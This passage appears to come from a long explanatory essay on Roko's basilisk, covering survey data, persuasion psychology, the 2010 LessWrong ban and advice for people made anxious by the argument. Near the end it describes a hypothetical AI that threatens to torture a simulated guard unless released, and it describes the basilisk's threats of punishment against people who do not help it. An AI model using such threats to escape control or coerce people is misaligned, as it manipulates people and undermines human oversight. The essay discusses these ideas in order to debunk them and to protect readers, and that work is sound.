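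Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans a vaguer question. Its *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports that 39% thought people's past behaviour towards AI and voice assistants would one day "be taken into account somehow". This could mean punishment, but it could also mean that a company will use old conversations to personalise its product. Movieguide's *Should We Be Polite to AI?*, which seems to describe the same poll, adds that 68% of the people who were kind to AI said that was just how they are. The largest of these surveys, YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025), covered 3,516 US adults but didn't ask for their reasons.

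Even a sincere answer about the robot uprising wouldn't show much belief in one, because saying "please" takes almost no effort. If it makes a person worse off by a hundredth of a unit and the punishment for rudeness is a loss of 10,000 units, being polite is worthwhile at any probability of punishment above one in a million. Giving up 20 units to avoid the same punishment is worthwhile only above one in 500. A person can therefore thank a chatbot just in case and still have no reason to do anything that Roko's AI would count as help. None of the surveys asked about Roko's argument, so they don't provide a newer estimate of how many people accept it.

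### How people use the argument in 2026

Most people who bring up the basilisk in public aren't trying to persuade anyone to obey it, and it has been a joke for years. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and her relationship with Elon Musk began after he thought of the same pun in 2018. According to the press release for a later song of hers, listening to it would make future AI overlords less likely to delete the listener's offspring. A 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* referred to the basilisk.

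In 2026, writers often used the basilisk to criticise the people who build AI. HeadTopics' *Basilisco de Roku*, a Spanish-language article from November, presents it as a symbol of the extreme beliefs of the industry's leaders, including accelerationism (which favours developing AI as fast as possible), longtermism and transhumanism. None of these beliefs depends on the basilisk. An accelerationist may expect AI to make people rich, and a longtermist may want to delay it. In Ingres's survey, most of the respondents who knew the argument thought it was wrong, which gives some reason to doubt that it has many sincere followers in the industry. But the respondents were blog readers, and nobody has put the same question to AI executives.

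Burneko's essay in Defector is also about the industry. He wrote it in September, after two Anthropic engineers had said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and one of them had put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Burneko complained that people who say such things mostly go on building AI, and that they want the public to argue about how to develop it instead of whether to. This reminded him of the basilisk, in which the future is already settled. His complaint could be right even if nobody at Anthropic fears the basilisk, and he offers no evidence that anyone there does.

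## Explaining why some people are persuaded and others are not

Several hypotheses could explain why the basilisk persuades a few people but not most, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on the argument itself. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether Pascal's wager converts people either. The evidence comes from the 2016 survey, a few studies of the broader claim that AI is dangerous, and research on less related subjects such as vaccination and electric shocks.

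### How far arguments about AI move people

Most arguments do not change most people's minds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four quick polls in which about 570 Americans took part. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs.

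One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, but only two arguments did less to raise their estimates. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People who call an argument convincing may therefore not have changed their minds, which is another reason to be cautious about the survey respondents who called Roko's argument correct.

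A live event had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

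Neither study involved a threat against the reader, but they suggest that it is normal for most people to dismiss an argument. We therefore need to explain why a minority take the basilisk seriously, rather than why most people don't.

### Shared premises

According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, the argument persuades only people who already accept about five very specific ideas. The American philosopher and psychologist William James described the general mechanism in an 1896 lecture, "The Will to Believe". He called a hypothesis live if it strikes a person as a real possibility and dead if it doesn't, so the same hypothesis can be live for one person and dead for another. James thought a person's willingness to act on a hypothesis showed whether it was live for them.

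William James imagined a letter from the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect. The letter promises infinite happiness to anyone who acknowledges him, threatens everyone else, and invites the reader to weigh an infinite gain against a finite sacrifice. James said that this was Pascal's logic and that it would have no effect on his audience, for whom the Mahdi was a dead hypothesis. He thought Pascal's wager would also fail with anyone who didn't already have some tendency to believe in masses and holy water. All pragmatic arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* calls them, have this limit, because they give someone who finds an idea absurd no new evidence for it.

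Many people don't see several parts of the basilisk argument as real possibilities. One commenter under Siggy's post, DrVanNostrand, ranked clones of himself below everyone except "Hitler-types" and similar people. Another had asked friends what they would do with a clone, and their answers included fighting it to the death and having it as a fourth player at bridge. A third wondered why anyone would give an AI the power to take over when they could just ask it for advice. DrVanNostrand had always assumed the basilisk was silly, and after reading a full explanation he thought it was worse than silly. A clear explanation can make the argument less persuasive by showing people how much they would have to believe.

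Technical knowledge of AI doesn't necessarily make the premises seem like real possibilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence. Someone who sees AI as a tool may find it hard to imagine an AI with its own policy of punishing people, however much they know about building AI. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

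If shared premises explain who is persuaded, those people should come mainly from communities like LessWrong. The survey can't confirm this, because it had no comparable group of outsiders. It shows that familiarity with the premises isn't enough, since most respondents who knew the argument rejected it. At Harvard, by contrast, newcomers to the subject changed their views the most. But the idea that something much cleverer than people might destroy them is easy to grasp without any decision theory, and the people who knew the subject had probably heard Soares's case before.

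### Trust in the people who take it seriously

Few readers can check whether an AI that followed a logical decision theory would punish anyone. *Redux: Who's afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, an article on a science-writing blog, jokes that most people who look into the basilisk give up when they reach the phrase "timeless decision theory". Those who continue have to judge the argument partly by who seems worried about it.

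In July 2010 the person who appeared to understand the theory best was Yudkowsky, who had invented it. His comment announcing the ban, which Singler quotes in *Don't read this post* (2016), said that Roko's post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify closing the discussion even if the ideas were false, which he hoped they were. A reader who couldn't follow the theory might well have concluded that Yudkowsky thought the danger could be real. People still disagree about what the ban meant. A commenter on *Redux* insisted that Yudkowsky never took the basilisk seriously and was protecting those who did. The article's author replied that he either took it seriously as an information hazard or didn't. But a false idea can also be an information hazard, so the ban wasn't good evidence that the threat was real.

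In *The Einstein effect* (2021), Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues measured how much a source matters when people can't judge the content. They credited meaningless but impressive-sounding statements to either a scientist or a spiritual guru, and asked 10,195 people in 24 countries how credible the statements were. On a seven-point scale, the statements scored 0.70 points higher on average when credited to the scientist. The gap was smaller among more religious people, but even the highly religious tended to find the scientist more credible.

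This experiment used harmless nonsense, and calling a statement credible is much easier than giving up money because of it. Still, it suggests that the basilisk argument should most influence readers who respect the people discussing it but can't follow the theory themselves. Readers who consider LessWrong's leading writers cranks would take those writers' alarm as a reason to stop reading.

The AI Impacts poll may not count against this, even though an appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments at raising people's estimates of the risk. A commenter pointed out a likely reason for the poor result. The experts' implied estimate was around 5%, while respondents' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so many people who trusted the experts would have lowered their estimates.

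### Likeness to religion

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler examines how a community that defined itself partly against religion came to worry about a superhuman being that punishes those who have heard of it and not served it. *Redux* quotes her as saying that this explicitly secular group was adopting "religious categories, narratives and tropes". She took no position on whether the basilisk argument is sound.

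Singler's sources include LessWrong comments, Reddit threads and blog posts. They are good evidence that people noticed the basilisk's resemblance to religious ideas and argued about where religion ends and rationality begins, but not that the resemblance persuaded anyone. It could make the threat more persuasive or less. A familiar story about judgement and damnation is easier to follow and remember, and might revive an old fear in someone who grew up afraid of hell. But someone who has already rejected hell has practice rejecting this kind of story, and Singler reports that some people dismissed the basilisk as Pascal's wager reworked for futurologists. Comparing people who had a frightening religious upbringing with people who didn't might show which effect is stronger.

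The evidence on whether belief in hell changes behavior is mixed. In 2012 the psychologists Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla compared 67 countries and found that crime was lower where more people believed in hell, after allowing for belief in heaven, which went with higher crime. Countries differ in so many other ways that this can't show that fear of hell deters criminals. In *Reversing Pascal* (2022), Smilansky points out that many people who say they are religious live as though they weren't, and he thinks there are good reasons to doubt that all of them really believe, or believe strongly. If a punishment that people have heard about since childhood, from parents and priests they trust, often has so little effect on how they live, a blog post about punishment by an AI should rarely have a greater effect.

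### Fear and having something to do about it

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into acting. The sender typically claims that a harm is severe, that the audience is at risk, and that some action will prevent it. According to Kim Witte's influential 1992 theory, people who feel threatened and think they can do something about it try to reduce the danger, while those who feel threatened but helpless try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or attacking the message.

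*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the studies available at the time and supports this. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could protect themselves, and produced the most defensiveness when it didn't. Later reviews put the average effect of fear appeals at about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest. They also suggest that telling people the recommended action works helps more than telling them they are able to do it.

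Changing what people do is harder than changing what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most from 2020 or later. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

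In the popular version of the basilisk, the harm is extremely severe and readers become targets by reading about it. Unlike people frightened of tetanus, who can get a vaccine that works, people frightened of the basilisk can't be sure what would count as helping to create the AI, or whether their help would be enough. Witte's theory predicts that such a message will produce a lot of mockery and avoidance and very little obedience. This fits how people have responded, although they would also joke about the basilisk if they simply found it ridiculous. The theory also suggests that people with an obvious way to help, such as AI researchers and donors, are the most likely to comply.

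People may also resist a message because it tries to control them, a reaction that psychologists call reactance. Earlier findings on how reactance affects persuasion were inconsistent, so Ma, Ma and colleagues pooled 35 studies of threatening language in health messages, with 10,658 participants, in *Words that trigger* (2025). Few messages threaten people's freedom more openly than "help me or be tortured". The commenter who expected a mob with pitchforks was predicting something like reactance on a large scale.

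All of this research was about health. The closest evidence on AI is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how extinction relates to their own lives. The basilisk avoids the last problem because it threatens the reader personally. That might be why some people who can forget a warning about extinction can't forget the basilisk, but nobody has compared the two.

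Fear can also last without belief, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be troubled by a threat even if they don't think it is probable. One commenter on Siggy's post who has the disorder wasn't worried about the basilisk but had spent "huge amounts of time and energy" worrying about things just as unlikely. Survey respondents with the disorder also had higher rates of anxiety about the basilisk.

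### Ignoring how unlikely the punishment is

In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students to imagine facing either a $20 fine or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Some had to imagine a 1% chance of the penalty and others a 99% chance. The median answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
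| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The price people would pay to avoid the fine rose almost in line with its probability. For the shock, a risk 99 times as high raised the price by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that when an outcome stirs people's feelings, they respond mainly to whether it is possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later called this kind of response probability neglect.

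If people treat torture by an AI in the same way, their fear depends little on whether they put the chance at 1 in 5, as Ana did, or 1 in 37,000, as Ben did. A more vivid description of the punishment would frighten them more, and a good argument that it was improbable would hardly reassure them. If this explanation is right, the basilisk should trouble people who have a strong visual imagination or are already anxious when they hear it, whatever they think of its premises.

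Later studies have left the role of emotion in doubt. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. In Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that retested 28 published findings, researchers around the world gave more than 7,000 people this choice. This time, the kiss was slightly less popular at a 1% chance than when it was certain. The researchers didn't repeat the electric-shock experiment.

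Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov offered a different explanation in 2010. People can easily multiply a $20 fine by a probability because the fine is already a number, but an electric shock isn't a number. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov found that people were also less sensitive to probability when the outcome was an ordinary object. But Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz reported in 2014 that people choosing between medicines paid less attention to the probabilities of unpleasant side effects than to those of equivalent losses of money. People probably handle probabilities worse when the stakes aren't money. It is still unclear whether that is because they are frightened or because they have no number to multiply.

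People may treat a small probability as zero, or they may ignore how small it is. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey published an experiment in which people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Many bid nothing, many others bid far more than the expected loss, and relatively few bid in between. If people respond to the basilisk in the same way, a large group should treat the risk as zero and a small group should take it seriously, even if both groups would give it similar probabilities.

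### Threats that are easy to remember

Most possible threats never get anyone's attention. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to dangers. Weber used the word for the quality that makes people treat a leader as having exceptional or even supernatural powers. Agar and Vilaça argue that Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, has charisma, while climate change has very little. They compare this to conservation, where people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat.

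Agar and Vilaça separate good reasons for worry from bad ones by distinguishing intrinsic causes, which involve new evidence about the threat, from extrinsic causes, which don't. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a type of fungus that infects insects spreads to people and nearly wipes them out. A well-acted drama about the fungus is an extrinsic cause of worry, while a scientific paper reporting that the fungus had infected mice would be an intrinsic one.

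The basilisk has an unusual number of advantages that have nothing to do with whether an AI would punish anyone. It is named after a monster and comes with a warning that reading about it is dangerous. The founder of the site where it appeared banned it, and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". If the same argument had been called "the problem of retroactive incentives for donors", it probably wouldn't have spread beyond the site's comments.

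Charisma explains why people have heard of the basilisk better than it explains why anyone believes it. Most respondents to the 2016 survey knew the argument, but few accepted it. Agar and Vilaça's paper is also a conceptual argument with no experiment of its own. They don't estimate how much people should worry about superintelligence, so they can't show that people worry too much. They accept that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry a little more.

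Part of their case is that people have a finite pool of worry, an idea from the psychologist Elke Weber, so fear of Skynet leaves less concern for duller problems. Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, is similarly concerned that extreme visions of AI may be obscuring larger facts about it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the finite-pool idea for AI in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading that AI might cause a catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the finite pool, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts, but not against the simpler claim that a vivid threat attracts more worry than a dull one.

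### Refusing an argument without refuting it

Many people resist the basilisk without being able to say which premise is false. Scott Alexander defended this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals of those. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky. Since their theories contradicted one another, most had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and decided to trust the professors.

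He thinks most people are right to treat strange arguments this way, because otherwise any clever salesman or politician could talk them into anything. His examples include Pascal's mugging and Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. He had never heard a coherent case against either, or met anyone who fully accepted them and lived accordingly. He had heard of one man who took up fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's wager. That anecdote is second-hand, but it is the closest thing here to evidence that the wager converts people.

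On this view, the people most at risk from the basilisk are confident reasoners who have rarely been harmed by following an argument. Alexander speculates that this is one reason a study found so many engineers among terrorists, though other explanations are possible. His account fits LessWrong, where members admired people who took ideas seriously. It also fits the AI Impacts poll, in which people often rated an argument fairly compelling but did not change their estimate, although inattention would produce the same result.

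A commenter on Alexander's essay gave the example of a 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to sterilise people it considered unfit. Educated people at the time could offer many persuasive arguments for doing so. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons, but his vote looks better today than the majority's reasoning.

### Distrust of people who profit

Some people reject a threat because of who would benefit if they believed it. *Don't read this post* reports that some LessWrong members dismissed the basilisk as an attempt to increase donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When a commenter raised the same suspicion, Siggy pointed out that Yudkowsky had banned the argument, which would have made little sense if the aim was to raise money with it.

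In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued, against his own interest, that they should have more. If the same holds for the basilisk, an appeal for money would have made readers suspicious, while a ban that brought the site ridicule could have made the danger look more real.

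A speaker whom readers have reason to distrust may also be right. Insurers profit from fear of fire, but the risk of fire is real. When a speaker has a motive to exaggerate, their alarm stops counting as evidence, but any other evidence still counts. People who repeat the basilisk argument offer no other evidence about what a future AI would want, so a reader who stops trusting them has little reason left to believe it.

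### When is it reasonable to refuse?

Alexander's defence of refusing can be stated mathematically. A person who finds an argument convincing should multiply their odds that it is right by the share of right arguments they find convincing, divided by the share of wrong arguments they find convincing. A reader might give a strange argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right before examining it. If the reader finds 90% of right arguments and 60% of wrong ones convincing, being convinced multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance rises to about 1 in 670. An expert who also finds 90% of right arguments convincing, but only 1% of wrong ones, should multiply the same odds by 90, which raises the chance to about 8%.

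Nobody knows these percentages for arguments about superintelligences bargaining across time. People have almost no chance to learn from their mistakes on this subject, because no prediction about such a bargain has ever come true or failed. Readers, including those who know a lot of decision theory, therefore have good reason to think they are closer to the first case than the second. They can keep thinking about the argument for as long as they like without acting on it.

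Applying the same policy to everything would be a mistake. Alexander is glad that a few people follow strange arguments, because somebody has to find out when the accepted view is wrong. People may also be tempted to refuse only inconvenient conclusions. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog complains in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* that people apply the label "Pascal's wager" to conclusions that would require them to change their lives, even when the risk is as high as 10%. He says he has never heard anyone use it to dismiss worries that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear.

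A person who rejects the basilisk on these grounds can't use them to dismiss every warning about AI. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The researchers may be wrong, but a reader who can't judge the arguments and so defers to specialists should take estimates like these seriously.

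## Answering someone who is frightened or pressed by the argument

Someone can decide not to act on a strange argument and still lie awake over it. A friend who wants to help has to choose between discussing the threat and keeping quiet. Yudkowsky's ban was the one large attempt to keep people from hearing about the basilisk, and it failed badly.

### How the ban spread the argument

Yudkowsky replied shortly after Roko's post appeared in July 2010. His comment, which LessWrong's page on the affair reproduces, called Roko an idiot and scolded him in capital letters for not keeping quiet. He said he was banning the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough detail, and he wasn't sure he did either. He then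 deleted the post and its discussion, and the subject stayed banned on the site for about five years.

Anyone who read the second reason could easily conclude that Yudkowsky thought the blackmail might work. A few months later, an anonymous editor added a passage about the affair to RationalWiki's coverage of LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that just knowing it made it more likely to come true, and assured readers that "they really do believe that". LessWrong users who disagreed couldn't say so on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years.

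In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* published Auerbach's article. Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he thought the AI would exist, which was fairly close to Yudkowsky's own account. But Auerbach, like RationalWiki's editor, also thought at least some members believed everything the argument required.

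Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had been shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had promptly posted it in public. He said he had never believed Roko's own scenario, but had feared that some variant of it might work. Since no variant could do its readers any good, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He regretted not making clear that his anger didn't mean he agreed with Roko, but still defended the rule against spreading such ideas. He wrote this account after the affair had become an embarrassment, but it fits the doubts he expressed in 2010.

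In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger called the ban a bad strategy however likely it was that the argument could work. He argued that Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to the argument by scolding Roko on a public thread if somebody might be able to repair it. If nobody could, keeping the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information.

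### Caution or open refutation?

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Instructions for making a nerve agent are an example. Many people also use the term for false ideas that hurt those who hear them. If the basilisk argument is wrong, it fits this broader sense, because the harm it does comes from people believing or fearing it.

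The case for caution in sharing the argument is that hardly anyone needs to hear it, and someone who never does misses only an interesting puzzle. In the 2016 survey, about 6% of those who said how long they had worried about the basilisk had worried for at least a day. If other people react similarly, telling 100 of them about it as a joke would make about six of them worry for a day or more.

The case for open refutation is that people will come across a famous argument anyway, and may find the warnings before the answers. During the ban, frightened readers couldn't ask about it on the site used by the people best able to answer them. Open discussion also lets people correct mistakes about what the argument says. A commenter under Bensinger's essay added that someone might think of the idea independently, so developing a defence would probably work better in the long run than suppressing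 the idea.

LessWrong's page quotes Bostrom's paper as saying that "in many cases, the best response is no response". The ban drew attention to what it was supposed to hide, an example of the Streisand effect. But another commenter pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, citing Reddit's technology forum, where a program removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. The basilisk affair is therefore good evidence against publicly berating an author and then deleting a post that many people have already read, but much weaker evidence against quiet deletion or keeping a disturbing idea to oneself.

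### Someone who is curious

A person who enjoys the puzzle should get a proper answer. The quickest way is to find which of the six premises matters most to them, either by asking for a rough probability for each or by asking which one they would be most surprised to get wrong. Someone impressed by the decision theory probably needs to hear that the AI would do better to bluff than to carry out the threat. Someone who accepts this but thinks any chance of endless torture is too much needs to consider that a different AI might punish them for helping. Someone who thinks a copy's pain would be their own doesn't have to give up that view, because the argument can fail at another premise.

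It also helps to admit what is unsettled. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and nobody has proved that a logical decision theory would always refuse blackmail. Someone who later finds out that their friend hid this will have less reason to trust the rest of the answer.

The same questions can come from someone who isn't enjoying them. Sheppard Pratt, a mental health provider in Maryland, distinguishes enjoyable or challenging philosophical inquiry from rumination that feels necessary and causes distress. One sign of such rumination is that an answer brings relief rather than interest, and the person soon returns with a slightly different question.

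### Someone who is anxious

Most people who worry about the basilisk stop within an hour, so one clear explanation is a reasonable first response. But some people keep asking for more. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon reports that about once a month a new user would post about being worried. Others would explain why there was no need, and the user would ask about some case the explanation hadn't covered. In Raemon's experience, no amount of explanation satisfied these people. One commenter had been thinking about the subject for ten months and had spent the past few days reading about it. Critch's ideas about norms among advanced agents, which Raemon had recommended as a calmer way to think about it, had made this commenter more afraid.

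Clinical research helps to explain this, although none of it is about the basilisk. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have recurring unwanted thoughts and repeat certain actions, some of them purely mental, to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be one of these actions. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety. All those with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, compared with half of those with health anxiety, but both groups said that the same doubts soon came back. The researchers chose people who sought reassurance excessively, so the interviews don't show that explaining things to an ordinary worried person does harm.

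*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes the usual theory of why reassurance can keep a fear going. To recover, a person has to stay uncertain long enough to discover that the disaster they expect doesn't happen, and reassurance ends the uncertainty too early. Someone afraid of the basilisk can't wait to see whether the punishment comes, but they can still learn that they can live with not knowing.

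Refutations of the basilisk are especially poor reassurance. An honest one concludes that the punishment is very improbable, and a person who wants certainty will notice that it is still possible. Yudkowsky also said that he knew of further obstacles he wasn't disclosing, which gives an anxious reader something else to search for. Penzel (2013), in *To Be Or Not To Be, That Is The Obsession*, describes patients who spend hours a day on questions such as whether anything is real. He says that nobody can reason such doubts away, and one of his exercises is to resist looking up articles that disprove them. Someone with this problem should therefore stop reading refutations of the basilisk, even good ones.

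The closest clinical parallel is probably scrupulosity, a form of OCD that centres on sin or moral failure. For *A Study of the Experience and Understanding of Religious Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Thompson (2026) interviewed six members of the clergy, all of whom accepted that psychological treatment was useful. Thompson concluded that pastoral care conflicts with treatment mainly when a minister reassures someone to settle their doubts. A friend who knows some decision theory can easily make the same mistake by using that knowledge to declare a frightened person safe.

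A chatbot might make this worse. Zaboski and colleagues point out that relatives get tired of answering, but a person can keep asking a chatbot until the answer fits their exact doubt. Nobody has yet tested whether this interferes with treatment. Karr (2026), a psychologist who treats OCD, cites research suggesting that people are more likely to seek reassurance online when they feel ashamed or fear being judged. That could easily apply to people who know most others treat the basilisk as a joke.

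Simply refusing to answer can also go wrong. When Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed people with OCD and people with health anxiety, some of those with OCD said they felt angry or abandoned when others withheld reassurance, and most people in both groups kept asking or tried someone else. The researchers distinguish reassurance, which aims to make a person feel certain that they are safe, from support, which helps them cope with distress. A friend can therefore stop discussing the AI and still offer company or sympathy. It is kinder to agree on this beforehand, when the person is calm. The approach is promising, but the interviews didn't test whether it works, and seven of the ten people with health anxiety couldn't think of a time when they had sought support instead of reassurance.

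Karr also suggests techniques people can try themselves, such as waiting five minutes before seeking reassurance and gradually lengthening the delay, or answering the thought with "maybe that will happen, maybe not". Raemon suggests asking a friend for one or two serious conversations to understand the subject well enough to move on. The limit matters because a third or fourth conversation could easily become another source of reassurance.

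### When to get professional help

A person should see a doctor or therapist if the worry takes up an hour or more a day, disrupts their sleep, work or relationships, has lasted for several weeks, or has led them to start giving up money or plans to satisfy the AI. Raemon guesses, offhand, that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month.

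According to *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum* (2025), OCD affects around 2% of adults in the United States, and an estimated 57% of people with it don't get treatment. The main treatments are SSRI antidepressants and exposure and response prevention, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy in which patients deliberately face what they fear without doing what they usually do to relieve the fear. Penzel's patients, for example, listen several times a day to recordings that say the frightening thought is true.

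Friends shouldn't try this on each other. It could be particularly alarming for someone afraid of the basilisk, who may believe that thinking about the AI puts them in danger. Therapists will have met similar beliefs, since many people with OCD feel that thinking about an event makes it more likely. As a commenter under Raemon's post pointed out, a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it.

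Not everyone who is very frightened has OCD. A person who is convinced that an AI is already watching them or sending them messages may have psychosis and should see a doctor quickly. Anyone who is thinking about suicide or about hurting somebody else needs emergency help.

### "Do not think about it in detail"

Yudkowsky gave this advice so that nobody would give a superintelligence a motive for blackmail. Raemon's reason is simpler: if thinking about such threats is dangerous, people shouldn't do it, and if it isn't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. This overlooks a possibility that Raemon lists elsewhere in the same post, that the threat is real and people can do something practical about it.

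The advice can backfire with an anxious person, who may start checking how much they have already thought about the argument. The commenter who had been worrying for ten months was mainly afraid of how much they had already thought about it.

Evidence is also mixed on how well people can keep a thought out of their minds. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) reviews experiments in which people try not to think about a white bear. They usually think about it less while trying, but afterwards they think about it more than people who never tried. By contrast, *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) found no such rebound in 120 adults trained to block out specific thoughts, even when those thoughts were intense fears. Three months later, the suppressed fears were no less vivid than fears people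 hadn't practised suppressing, but they hadn't come back more strongly either.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what people do when they try to suppress a thought. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) points out that "try not to think" could mean blocking a thought, replacing it with another, distracting oneself or letting the mind wander, and that some of these work better than others. Mamat and Anderson trained their participants in a particular technique, which is very different from a friend saying "just forget about it".

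A safer version of the advice is to stop working on the problem but let thoughts about it come. The person stops reading, calculating and posting about the basilisk, and when the thought comes, they don't answer it. Penzel similarly teaches his patients not to avoid a thought, analyse it or argue with it.

### "Decide once never to act on such threats"

Blackmailers have little reason to threaten someone who never gives in. Deciding in advance not to give in also helps in practice, because the person doesn't have to refute every new version of the argument as soon as it comes up.

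Deciding not to give in to such threats gives no protection against an AI that can't predict who will refuse or doesn't care. An anxious person may also wonder whether they decided too late or really meant it, and start repeating the decision to themselves as another form of reassurance. A rule against giving in to any threat is far too broad, because someone who followed it would have to defy a robber with a knife.

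It works better as a narrow rule about actions, such as "I won't give money, change my plans or hurt anyone to avoid punishment by an AI that doesn't exist yet." Having a frightening thought doesn't break this rule, and the person doesn't have to convince any AI that they will keep it. The rule relies on the judgement that such punishment is too improbable to act on. A person could reconsider it if new evidence came from outside their own reasoning, for example if an existing AI began threatening people.

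### Someone pressed for money, work or loyalty

A recruiter might say that a future AI will punish anyone who doesn't give money to his group. Even if the threat were real, it wouldn't follow that he should get the money. The person he is pressing can first ask whether helping a different project would do just as well. An AI that only wants to exist has no reason to care who receives a donation, but the recruiter does. If he says that only his group counts, he needs to explain how he knows what an AI that nobody has built would prefer. The person can also ask what he gains, whether he objects to outside advice, and whether his demands grow each time someone meets them.

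Asking who gains can mislead people too. One commenter under Bensinger's essay suspected that Yudkowsky had staged the affair to promote his blog, because the site had attracted a lot of attention. Others replied that secret plots rarely succeed outside fiction, that LessWrong carried no advertising, and that the publicity was bad. A recruiter's profit from the threat is a reason to check what he says, but it doesn't prove that he is lying, since he may sincerely believe it.

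Nobody seems to have used Roko's argument to control anyone, but people have long used threats of divine punishment that way, so the possibility is worth preparing for. If the person making the demand also controls the listener's job or housing, the listener needs practical help from people outside the group more than a better understanding of decision theory.

The demand could also come from an AI that already exists. Another commenter imagined an AI that threatens to simulate and torture its guard unless the guard releases it, and recalled that a similar argument had worked at least once in an experiment with a human playing the AI. Somebody else suggested that the AI might instead offer to protect the guard from the basilisk. In either case, the guard should report the conversation, and no one person should be able to release the AI.

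### An example

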